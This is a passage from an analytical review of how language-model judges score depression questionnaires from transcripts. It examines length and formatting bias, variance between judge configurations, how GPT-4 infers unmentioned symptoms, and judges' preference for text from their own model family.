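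No rule can recover information that isn't in the transcript, but scoring silence as 0 makes the direction of the error predictable and leaves the judge less room to guess. The prompt should state whichever rule the team chooses, and the results should include the number of items with evidence next to each total. Suppose chatbot A scores 22 with evidence on 15 items, and chatbot B scores 14 with evidence on nine. Both average about 1.5 points per item with evidence, so the difference in coverage could account for the whole gap between their totals.

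### Misread remarks and neutral text

A speaker without symptoms has none to disclose, but longer replies can still raise the score through the judge's mistakes. The judge may misread any passing remark about a bad night or a dull week as a symptom. Suppose the chance of wrongly giving 1 point to an item is 1 − exp(−L / 15,000), where L is the number of words. A healthy speaker would then score an average of 2.0 points on the BDI-II at 1,500 words and 3.2 at 2,500. This counts as verbosity bias because the transcripts differ only in length and neither conveys any symptoms.

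False positives of this kind are common, whether or not length causes them. In Lin's interviews, participants who reported few or no symptoms (a PHQ-8 total of 4 or less) still screened positive with 35% of the judges that ranked participants reasonably well.

Neutral text can also lower a score. If a speaker spends 150 words on feeling hopeless, those words make up 30% of a 500-word transcript but only 6% of a 2,500-word transcript that is otherwise about work and holidays. A judge that goes by overall impression may rate the hopelessness lower in the longer transcript. A judge that looks for the strongest statement on each item should be less affected by this dilution but more prone to false positives, because each additional paragraph is another place where it could mistake something for a symptom. Greater length could therefore raise a particular judge's scores, lower them or barely change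 them.

### Preferences for longer answers

In most experiments on verbosity bias, a judge picks the better of two answers. According to Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench popularised this method in 2023, after GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Saito and colleagues found in the same year that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality, according to a review by Borisov and colleagues.

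Soumik tested five newer judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question and then an expanded version meant to add words but no facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The length preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Soumik measured formatting preference the same way, using pairs with the same content in Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose.

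| Judge | Length preference, basic prompt | Length preference, step-by-step prompt | Formatting preference, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance can move a length preference by nearly 0.3 in either direction. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. The values for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference, so Soumik's conclusion that Claude favours concise answers is only weakly supported. Both values also became positive with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so a length preference measured with one prompt may not hold for the same model with a different prompt.

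Soumik writes in one passage that all the models preferred shorter answers, but the results table shows that three of the five preferred longer ones. Also, 16 of the 50 expanded answers were shorter than the originals. Soumik scored each pair by actual length, so the signs in the table are correct, but those 16 pairs don't test the effect of padding as intended.

A second test shows that the judges also respond to content. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs. So a judge can recognise missing information and still give credit for padding.

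Studies that compare naturally written texts have trouble separating the effect of length from that of other differences between the texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. Among pairs with a clear winner, the longer summary won 74% of the time, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The average difference in length fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

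The drop from 74% to 57% suggests that length mattered a great deal, but the rewriting also changed the content. A longer first draft may have won because it covered more of the article, much as a longer interview covers more symptoms. The study had no human ratings to show whether the longer drafts were better. According to Borisov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of length and content, and attributed most of the advantage of longer answers to their additional information.

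The rewriting was necessary because models are poor at following length instructions. GPT-OSS-120b was the most accurate, but only 60% of its first drafts were within 10% of the target length. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figure was 7%. Two chatbots told to reply in 100 words may therefore produce transcripts of different lengths.

Du and colleagues had people and model judges listen to pairs of spoken replies and choose the better one. People chose the longer reply more often than the shorter one by 12.9 percentage points. The gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 17.3 figure is for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone, although the paper's text presents it as though it applied to model judges in general.

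People chose the longer reply 56.5% of the time (95% interval 53.6% to 59.3%). Qwen-Omni-Turbo did so 58.6% of the time, which is within that interval, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often than people, at 52.0%. These figures don't show that model judges are more biased towards length than people are. People's preference may also be reasonable if the longer replies were more helpful, since a preference for length is a bias only to the extent that it goes beyond what the content justifies.

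The number of turns in a dialogue and the length of each turn may have different effects. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, generated 400 simulated job interviews and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 which of two interviews was less likely to be AI-generated. Both models slightly disfavoured longer interviews but more strongly favoured interviews with longer utterances.

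The prompt told the judges to ignore the length of the conversation, and De Baer and colleagues conclude that the instruction works. They didn't test the judges without it, so the small effect of total length could have other causes. The interviews also came from two generation methods that produced different lengths, and one method won far more often than the other (71% against 2% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge). If the regression didn't account for the method, part of the apparent effect of length may be a difference between the methods. The opposite signs are still a good reason to record words per reply as well as total words. A chatbot that gives ten long answers and one that gives thirty short ones can have the same word count but affect a judge differently.

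### Formatting and tone

Four of Soumik's five judges had a strong preference for Markdown over plain prose with the same content. Claude Sonnet 4 had a formatting preference of +0.68 but no clear length preference, so a judge that passes a length test may still have a large style bias.

Soumik also checked whether people share the preference for Markdown, which could mean that it is simply easier to read. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests that the versions were about equally good. Two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to measure the human preference precisely, but the difference between the annotators and the most extreme judges is large.

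The preference for Markdown depended on the subject. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time. For creative writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only ten questions, judged in both orders. A conversation about someone's mood is closer to creative writing than to mathematics, so Markdown may matter less in scoring one. It could still matter when one chatbot answers a question about sleep with a bulleted list and another with a sentence.

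Tone is harder to separate from symptoms than formatting is. A judge can score the same text with and without bullet points, but rewording a complaint often changes its meaning. The BDI-II's statements about sadness, for example, differ mainly in strength. A speaker who calls everything unbearable may be severely depressed or may just talk that way. Someone who habitually exaggerates might also choose the strongest statement on the paper questionnaire, so a high score from the judge would match their self-report. A test for bias from tone therefore needs speakers whose symptoms are fixed independently of their wording.

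### From preferences to symptom scores

The experiments on preferences don't show whether length raises or lowers a depression score, or by how much. A judge that prefers longer answers gives them credit for being thorough, but on a depression questionnaire a higher score means more severe symptoms. A judge might treat long, fluent replies as signs of energy and good concentration, and lower the score on those items. A judge that reacts to the number of complaints might raise the total instead.

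The size of a judge's preference between two texts doesn't show how many points apart it would score them, because a tiny advantage can decide every comparison. If padding added 0.1 points to each item score, the padded transcript could win every direct comparison, but its BDI-II total would be only about 2 points higher. A judge could also score every long transcript several points too high even if no one ever asked it to compare two.

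Some evidence comes from scoring one text at a time. Borisov and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2023) on reward models, which give each answer a numerical score and are used to train chatbots. These models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't make the answers more helpful. Length can therefore distort an absolute score as well as a choice between two texts, although these scores were still for quality.

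Explicit criteria may limit the effect of length. Du and colleagues also had judges check each spoken reply against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. Very short replies scored badly, but beyond a certain length, longer replies scored little better. Human and model judges also agreed more when using these criteria than when choosing between two replies. A questionnaire scored item by item resembles such a checklist, so it may be less sensitive to padding than an overall judgement. But the replies in this study came from different systems and differed in much more than length.

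Lin found that talkative participants screened positive more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted. This evidence is more direct, because the judges scored an actual depression questionnaire. Lin correlated the share of judges that screened each participant positive with how much that participant said. The partial correlation, controlling for PHQ-8 scores, was 0.25 among the 189 participants of the main set and 0.26 among 86 others. Rough 95% intervals are 0.11 to 0.38 and 0.05 to 0.45, so the association is probably real but could be quite weak.

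Verbosity bias is one possible cause. Another is that participants who say more reveal more of their symptoms, so the judge misses fewer. A third is that the PHQ-8 measures depression imperfectly. Two people with the same total can differ in how depressed they are, and if the more depressed one also talks more, the judge may be detecting a difference that the totals don't reflect. Participants with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress also screened positive more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted, and they may have had more to talk about.

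The correlation can't distinguish between these causes, because nobody varied transcript length while keeping the symptoms the same. It also comes from open models with at most 21 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger current models may respond to length differently.

### Gemma's distress and the length of its replies

A chatbot's expressive language can look like a symptom. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) describes tests in which nine models were repeatedly told that their answers were wrong. Many of the questions were puzzles with no solution. Google's Gemma 3 27B often expressed despair and self-criticism in its replies. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of Gemma's replies scored at least 5, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

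The judge in this experiment finds the most negative quote in a reply and rates its intensity, rather than filling in a clinical questionnaire. A BDI-II judge given the same transcripts might give points for self-dislike or worthlessness but would have no information about sleep or appetite. The experiment is still relevant because it compares chatbots whose replies differed in both length and style, on a scale where a higher score means more distress.

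The comparison between model families does not adjust for length, although the scoring method depends on length by design. Adding text to a reply can only raise the score of its most negative quote or leave it unchanged. Suppose every 100 words have a 5% chance of containing a quote that scores 5 or more. A reply of 447 words, Gemma's average on one set of puzzles, would have a 20% chance of containing such a quote, and a reply of 1,074 words would have a 42% chance.

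Length is unlikely to explain the difference between Gemma and the other models. Averaged over all the tests, 35% of Gemma's replies scored at least 5. If another model's replies reached that score 1% of the time, they would have to be about 43 times as long to reach it 35% of the time through length alone.

Scores can also fall sharply after fine-tuning with little change in reply length. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm reply to imitate and a frustrated one to avoid. The share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%, while the average length on the same set of puzzles fell only from 447 to 433 words.

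Training Gemma only to imitate calm replies didn't reduce distress. The two versions trained this way wrote longer replies, averaging 836 and 1,074 words, and the wordier version scored slightly higher than the original. Soligo and colleagues speculate that more text gave the model more chances to express emotion, and the accompanying post, also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, attributes the increase to wordier replies. This is plausible but unproven, because the training also changed what the replies contained. Words, as opposed to numbers and symbols, made up 49% of the original replies and 69% of those from the wordier version. The judge may have found more distress in the longer replies because they expressed more, or because it had more text to search for the most negative quote.

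Longer conversations alone didn't raise the scores. When the user replied with "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, the average score for the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7 from turn to turn. With rejections, it rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Gemma's own earlier replies also contributed. When the researchers replaced them with a note that the text had been omitted, about 14% of replies scored at least 5 by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see them. A chatbot's style early in an interview can thus influence what it expresses later, which changes the transcript itself rather than biasing the judge.

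Soligo and colleagues controlled for style only in tests where a model continued a reply that Gemma had begun. They used these tests to compare models before and after their final training, and to see whether the retrained Gemma could recover from a very frustrated start. Claude paraphrased Gemma's openings beforehand so that the other models wouldn't pick up its style. But the paraphrases kept the original tone, and the judge scored only the continuations, which each model wrote in its own style.

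Soligo and colleagues wanted to know how much distress the models express, and expressive language is part of the answer, so this isn't necessarily a flaw for their purpose. It would be a problem for anyone who treated the scores as a measure of depression. Gemma's most frustrated replies often contain words such as "struggling" and "breath", while GPT-5.2's are almost entirely technical. We can't tell from the scores whether two models that convey the same difficulty in different styles would get the same rating.

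The judge seems to have reacted to single words when it gave the calmer models some of their highest scores. On ordinary user prompts, the highest-scoring reply from OLMo, an open model, got a 5. The printed excerpt is about accessibility settings and contains the phrase "unbearable text mode". GPT-5.2 also got a 5 for a calculus answer in which a radius would have to "expand violently". If these excerpts include the quotes that the judge rated, it mistook technical language for strong negative emotion. Each reply was the most extreme of about 800, so such errors seem rare, but a model that writes more gives the judge more chances to make them.

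In a separate test, Soligo and colleagues included style in the rating criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to provoke emotions in longer conversations, and Claude Opus 4 rated each whole transcript for anger, fear, depression and frustration. The instructions listed "low-energy responses" as a sign of depression and short or terse replies as a sign of anger. A chatbot that is brief by default could therefore get a higher anger score for its brevity alone, whereas the usual concern is about long replies.

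The later post *Gemma Gets Help* repeated the main finding with a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and checked the judge's scores against human labels for 100 samples. On mathematics problems, Gemma 3's average frustration rose from about 1 in the first turn to 8 in the twentieth. But in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) couldn't provoke the same reaction in a newer Gemma model and found no clear reason for the difference.

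## How much the score depends on the model that does the rating

In the eRisk interviews of 2025, each model scored only the conversations it had conducted, so a high score could reflect either severe scoring or thorough interviewing. Lin avoided this problem by having every judge model score the same interviews, but the scores still differed widely. One participant, who had reported mild symptoms (a PHQ-8 total of 5), screened positive with half of the 880 configurations Lin tried.

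### 880 ways to score one interview

A configuration is a complete procedure for turning a transcript into a score. Lin started with 11 open models of 1.2 to 21 billion parameters. Each model read either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation, and received one of five instructions: fill in the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported, answer as the participant would, or use indirect cues such as tone and avoidance.

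When a model rated the eight items one by one, it answered with digits from 0 to 3, with letters from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"), or with the same letters in reverse order. Lin used either the most likely answer or the probability-weighted average, which makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 ways of scoring by item. Asking directly for the total, always in digits, adds 5 × 2 = 10 more. With two transcript views and 11 models, there are 40 × 2 × 11 = 880 combinations.

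Lin finalised the analysis code before comparing any output with the participants' own PHQ-8 totals. After analysing the 189 main interviews, Lin ran the unchanged procedure once on 86 more from the same laboratory. A fully automated interviewer conducted these, and speech-recognition software transcribed them. The repeat used only the participants' words, which left 440 configurations.

### Separating the participant from the judge

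Suppose one judge gives Ana 4 points and Ben 8, and a second judge gives Ana 12 and Ben 14. The second judge averages 7 points more than the first, which is an effect of the judge. Ben averages 3 points more than Ana, which is a stable difference between participants because it remains after averaging over the judges. The gap between Ana and Ben also depends on the judge, since it is 4 points with the first and 2 with the second. Statisticians call this an interaction between participant and judge.

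Lin did the same calculation with five factors (participant, model, instruction, answer format and transcript view) for the 330 configurations that add up probability-weighted item scores. This divides the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) into shares for each factor and each combination of factors, which add up to 100%.

In the main set, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%, equivalent to standard deviations of about 2.6 and 1.6 PHQ-8 points. Another 15.8% came from answer formats that affected some models differently from others, and 8.1% from models that disagreed about how participants compared. The participants' share rises only to 31% even if every component that involves the participant is counted toward it. In the repeat, the choice of model explained 26.2% of the variance and stable differences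 between participants explained 13.0%.

These percentages depend on which models and participants were included. A set with more severely depressed participants would raise the participants' share, and a set of more similar models would lower the models' share. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, the models' share ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 times the participants' share, compared with 2.8 times in the full set.

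The 30.0% matters less when comparing two speakers, because a constant offset cancels out. Lin's reliability coefficients, which run from 0 to 1, are therefore higher when only the differences between participants matter than when the level of the score does too. For a single model, instruction and format, they were 0.37 and 0.11. Averaging over all models, instructions and formats raised them to 0.85 and 0.55.

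A reliability of 0.37 is still low, and the choice of configuration also affected group comparisons. In the main set, women reported slightly more symptoms than men, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With 16% of the configurations, men had the higher average. Another 14% produced a nominally significant sex difference that was absent from the self-reports, and a researcher who had tried only one of those could have published that difference as a finding.

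### Good ranking with the wrong offset

Studies of depression judges often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, it is the chance that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen participant with a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more than to a randomly chosen participant below 10. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Adding 5 points to every judge score leaves the AUC unchanged because participants stay in the same order, but everyone the judge had scored from 5 to 9 now screens positive.

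Lin illustrates this with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, whose typical configurations had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would screen positive on their own questionnaire. The Qwen configuration would flag 24 people, including 16 of these 30, and miss the other 14. The Mistral configuration would flag 80 people, including 51 who had screened negative, and miss one of the 30.

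Lin picked this pair because it was the most extreme among configurations with typical and nearly equal AUCs. Flagging 24 people is unusually few for Qwen2.5 7B, whose configurations flagged a median of 67%. But large gaps were common. Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs whose AUCs differed by no more than 0.02 had a median difference of 28 percentage points in the share of participants they flagged.

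The offset accounted for 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Near the middle of the range, one extra point of offset added about 13 flagged people per 100. The relationship exists partly because both figures come from the same scores, but a judge's offset is nearly enough to predict how many people it will flag. The table gives each model's median over its 80 configurations.

| Model | Median AUC | Median share flagged (range) | Median offset in points |
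|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 99% (0–100) | +7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.59 | 50% (0–100) | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.70 | 84% (0–100) | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 97% (58–100) | +7.2 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 0.63 | 79% (3–99) | +4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 85% (21–100) | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 67% (17–98) | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill 7B | 0.67 | 80% (1–100) | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 24% (0–68) | −0.4 |
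| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.85 | 33% (1–82) | +0.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.81 | 14% (0–46) | −0.8 |

Lin concludes that larger models ranked participants better but were not better calibrated. The medians suggest that larger models may also be better calibrated, because only the three largest have a median offset within a point of zero. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the ranges show that with poorly chosen settings, any of the three could still produce a positive-screening rate far from the 30% of participants who screened positive on their own questionnaires.

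Correcting the offset would not remove every disagreement. Lin had each configuration select its highest-scoring 30% of participants, so that differences in how severely the configurations scored no longer mattered. Two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 still made different decisions about 18% of participants, and about 30% of the people selected by one were not selected by the other.

### Letters, instructions and software

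Lin compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one setting to find out which settings matter. The table shows the median share of participants whose result changed, first with the usual cut-off of 10 and then with both configurations selecting the same number of participants.

| What changed | Cut-off of 10 | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| The next model size in the same family | 28% | 22% |
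| One overall total instead of eight items | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms count as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters in reverse order | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist instruction | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the answer labels A to D is the clearest case of a change without clinical meaning, because the symptoms and answer options stayed the same. It changed the share of flagged participants by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 in the worst case. A model that tends to choose a particular letter, whatever it stands for, would produce this result. Using digits avoids much of the problem and also gave better rankings of participants, with a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

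The instruction to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent differs because it changes the judge's task. It reduced the number of positive screens for 10 of the 11 models, but its effect was smaller when each configuration selected the same number of dialogues, so it mostly lowered scores overall. Asking for an experienced psychiatrist's opinion, which many prompts do, made little difference.

The software that runs the model can also affect its ratings. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B a second time as a compressed file in a different software library, with all other settings the same. This changed a median of 21% of decisions and up to 35%, though either the compression or the library could be responsible. A team that updates its software between scoring chatbot A and chatbot B could therefore create a difference in their scores. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of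 decisions, but up to 37%.

### Do well-chosen configurations agree?

The grid of 880 configurations is deliberately broad. It includes models with about a billion parameters, reversed letters and configurations that rank participants worse than chance. Because nobody is likely to use most of the 880, Lin calculated how often two randomly chosen configurations disagree about a participant within each of several narrower sets.

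| Set | Configurations | Disagreement at the cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% |
| AUC of at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% |
| One fixed configuration per model | 11 | 32% |
| Questionnaire or psychiatrist instruction, digits, weighted item scores | 44 | 31% |
| AUC, sensitivity and specificity all at least 0.70 | 75 | 12% |

The objection is partly right, since disagreement falls from 44% to 12% in the strictest set. But the judges in that set agree partly because of how they were selected. They had to pass tests of sensitivity (the share of people with a positive questionnaire that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of people with a negative one that it clears). At a fixed cut-off of 10, a judge with a large offset fails one of these tests, so only judges with a small offset can enter the set. Finding them also requires reference scores, which are not available for a chatbot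 under test. For 53% of the participants, even these 75 configurations did not all agree.

The set of 44 is a fairer guide for someone choosing a configuration in advance, because Lin defined it without looking at the questionnaire results. Its disagreement rate of 31% is lower than 44%, but two defensible configurations still give different results for nearly one participant in three. The rate for the corresponding set in the repeat was 30%.

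These figures may not apply to current models. The licences for the interviews required local processing, so Lin could use only small open models, which answered without reasoning first. Leading models are far more capable, and Lin's results suggest that they may disagree less, since different settings of the larger models gave more similar decisions. The interviews were also all in English and followed one laboratory's protocol.

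No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is unclear whether the models' ratings differ more than human ratings would. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from the task, especially when an interview leaves several symptoms unmentioned.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

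Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely its items go together. For k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Across Lin's configurations, alpha had almost no correlation with AUC (0.02 in the main set and −0.06 in the repeat), even though the median alpha was 0.91, which would look excellent for a questionnaire filled in by people. Alpha was somewhat informative within a single model, where its median correlation with AUC was 0.51 in the main set and 0.34 in the repeat.

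A judge can get a high alpha by basing every item's score on one overall assessment of the dialogue. Suppose it picks a number from 0 to 3 at random for each participant and uses it for all eight items. If each item has a variance of v, the totals have a variance of 64v, and alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 8/64) = 1, even though the scores contain no information about the participants. Agreement between items is some evidence that they measure the same thing when a person answers eight separate questions, but not when one model infers all eight answers from the same overall assessment.

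### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 infer missing symptoms

Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, examined this kind of inference symptom by symptom. They used short essays in which 955 people in the United States and Britain described whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks, along with the same people's answers to the PHQ-9. GPT-4 first scored the symptoms that an essay explicitly mentioned. It then estimated scores for the other symptoms from those scores and added them all up.

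In one example, the text describes feeling overwhelmed by domestic and financial responsibilities, being annoyed with oneself and avoiding other people. GPT-4 gave 2 points each for depressed mood and worthlessness. It added 1 point each for loss of interest, fatigue, and sleep, appetite and psychomotor problems, and justified the appetite point by writing that "stress often affects eating habits". Five of the 9 points came from symptoms the text didn't mention. GPT-4 also called the total moderate, although moderate symptoms start at 10 on the PHQ-9.

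Most of the scores were such estimates, since GPT-4 found an explicit mention for only 26% of the items on average. Depressed mood came up in 96% of the essays, which is unsurprising given the question, but appetite came up in only 5% and psychomotor problems in 3%. The average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the writers' own item scores was 0.57 for explicit symptoms and 0.39 for inferred ones. For suicidal thoughts, the correlation was 0.75 when they were explicit and 0.21 when they were inferred.

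Ganesan and colleagues used regressions to find which explicit symptoms GPT-4 relied on to estimate the others. Depressed mood and loss of interest influenced its estimates of nearly every other symptom. Sleep problems influenced its estimates of fatigue and appetite, but not the reverse. Nearly every symptom raised its estimate of fatigue, while fatigue hardly affected its estimates of the others. A speaker who talks mainly about low mood could therefore get more inferred points than one who talks mainly about being tired, even if their questionnaire totals would be the same.

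In GPT-4's scores, psychomotor problems correlated more strongly with the other symptoms than they did in the self-reports, and suicidal thoughts correlated less strongly. Ganesan and colleagues describe this as overemphasis and underemphasis, respectively. The instructions may partly explain the result for psychomotor problems. GPT-4 had to estimate that item from the others in about 97% of the essays, and scores derived from other items will correlate with them. Estimating items this way can also raise alpha without adding any evidence.

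GPT-4 also rarely gave the top score. On fatigue, 35% of the writers gave themselves a 3, while GPT-4 gave a 3 to 0.4% of them. On sleep, the figures were 30% and 0.4%. Ganesan and colleagues call GPT-4's share of zeros very similar to that in the self-reports. This is true for depressed mood, but GPT-4 gave more zeros than the writers did for suicidal thoughts (88% compared with 60%) and appetite (57% compared with 31%). Based on the published distributions, the average total works out to about 6.6 from GPT-4 and 11.6 from the writers. GPT-4 ranked people fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 with self-report in a subsample of 209, but scored them about 5 points too low on average. Most of Lin's smaller models scored people too high.

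Two models can have nearly the same overall accuracy but score individual symptoms differently. Totals from GPT-5, the newer model, correlated with self-report about as well as GPT-4's (0.68), but its scores for individual symptoms matched less well. For concentration, the correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4. GPT-5 rated 13% of the essays as containing explicit suicidal thoughts, and GPT-4 rated 5.6% that way.

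### Do judges favour text from their own family?

When a judge model scores chatbots instead of people, it may treat chatbots it is related to differently. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own text self-preference, and also apply the term to text from other models by the same developer. An influential 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. They compared the scores a model gave its own text with those it gave other models' text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that this measure is weak because a model's own text may score higher for being better.

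Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one to control for answer quality. Their regression predicts the score a model gives as a judge from the human score and the judge's general severity. A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own answers higher than predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

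The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, and adjusting for length barely changed them. But the human ratings are an imperfect control. The three raters often disagreed about finer distinctions, and any real difference in quality they missed would look like self-preference in the regression.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects when judges chose the better of two answers. The study held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from judges from the other three model families. Each family's answers received more support from their own family's judge, with the advantage ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. In 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adjusting for the human verdict did not shrink the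 effect.

Awuni and colleagues also suggest that a model may prefer text from its own family because that text is more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and text from a model's own family was about twice as predictable, word for word, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the same features might make a text both predictable and highly rated.

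*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that style is one reason models favor their own answers. When another model rewrote the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and its larger 70B version in the same style, the smaller model's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The study used a panel of three models as its reference for quality, and the panel's verdicts matched human ones in 74% of 100 comparisons.

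Chen and colleagues also found much more self-preference in very small models, but poor judgement could produce the same result. If a model's answers deserve to win 10% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, and the extra 40 percentage points will count as self-preference.

More recent models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and rank all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, so the models were probably reacting to the text itself. When they rated the clinician's side of simulated consultations, the effect was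 about 0.6 places.

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. This is probably because Terra scores all answers strictly. Strictness lowers a judge's scores but doesn't affect its rankings, so a strict judge can favour its own answers and still give them lower scores than other judges do.

Ansari and colleagues used the other models as their standard of quality because the physicians' review was still incomplete. This standard is weaker than a human one because models can make the same errors. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had four models and two psychotherapists rate the therapist's skill in 35 simulated therapy sessions. The models gave nearly perfect scores and agreed more with one another than with the psychotherapists, who were more critical.

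### Favouritism when a high score means illness

A judge model that favours text from its own model family could raise or lower a symptom total, as could one that prefers long answers. It might rate symptoms lower if it treats its family's text as clear and sensible, or higher if it treats that text as more credible and accepts every complaint at face value. There may also be no effect, because the judge is rating symptoms instead of choosing the better answer.

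The four studies of self-preference didn't test whether it affects scores on a clinical questionnaire, because their judges rated the quality of answers. If a judge is from the same model family as only one of two chatbots, any such effect would bias their scores differently, and using the same judge for both wouldn't remove it.

Measuring the effect requires judges from both families. Suppose judge A gives chatbot A 14 points and chatbot B 18, while judge B gives both 20. Judge A scores its own family's chatbot 6 points lower than judge B does, but the other chatbot only 2 points lower. A general difference in severity would be the same for both chatbots, so the remaining 4 points depend on the pairing of judge and chatbot. Either judge could be underrating its own family's chatbot, and a third judge from an unrelated family would help to show which.

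The eRisk interviews of 2025 included one such pairing, but without the crossed design. GPT-4o scored personas that also ran on GPT-4o, and it gave the lowest totals of the four models. This would fit a judge that gives lower scores to familiar text. But GPT-4 also gave low scores to essays by people, so GPT models may generally rate symptoms as mild, which would explain the result equally well.

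## Setting up the scoring and testing it without human ratings

Clinicians' ratings take time and money to collect, and a chatbot under test usually has none. A team can still prevent some errors by how it sets up the scoring, and detect others by editing transcripts or comparing judges. These methods can't prove that a judge scores severity correctly, but they can show that its scores depend on something else.

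### Separate the interviewer from the judge

Two eRisk teams started with one model in both roles and later switched to two. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* reports that a single model often failed to keep a conversation coherent while tracking 21 symptoms, and Gong and Guecha found that a single model's totals were unstable. Neither team published figures comparing the two setups, and the switch roughly doubled Gong and Guecha's costs. The 2025 results don't show which setup is more accurate. A single-model run by DS@GT had an average error of about 6.9 points, slightly less than the 7.6 points for SINAI's worst two-model run, but the teams also used different models.

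A better reason to separate the roles is that it makes the scores testable. Once the team has saved the finished transcript, any number of judges can score it.

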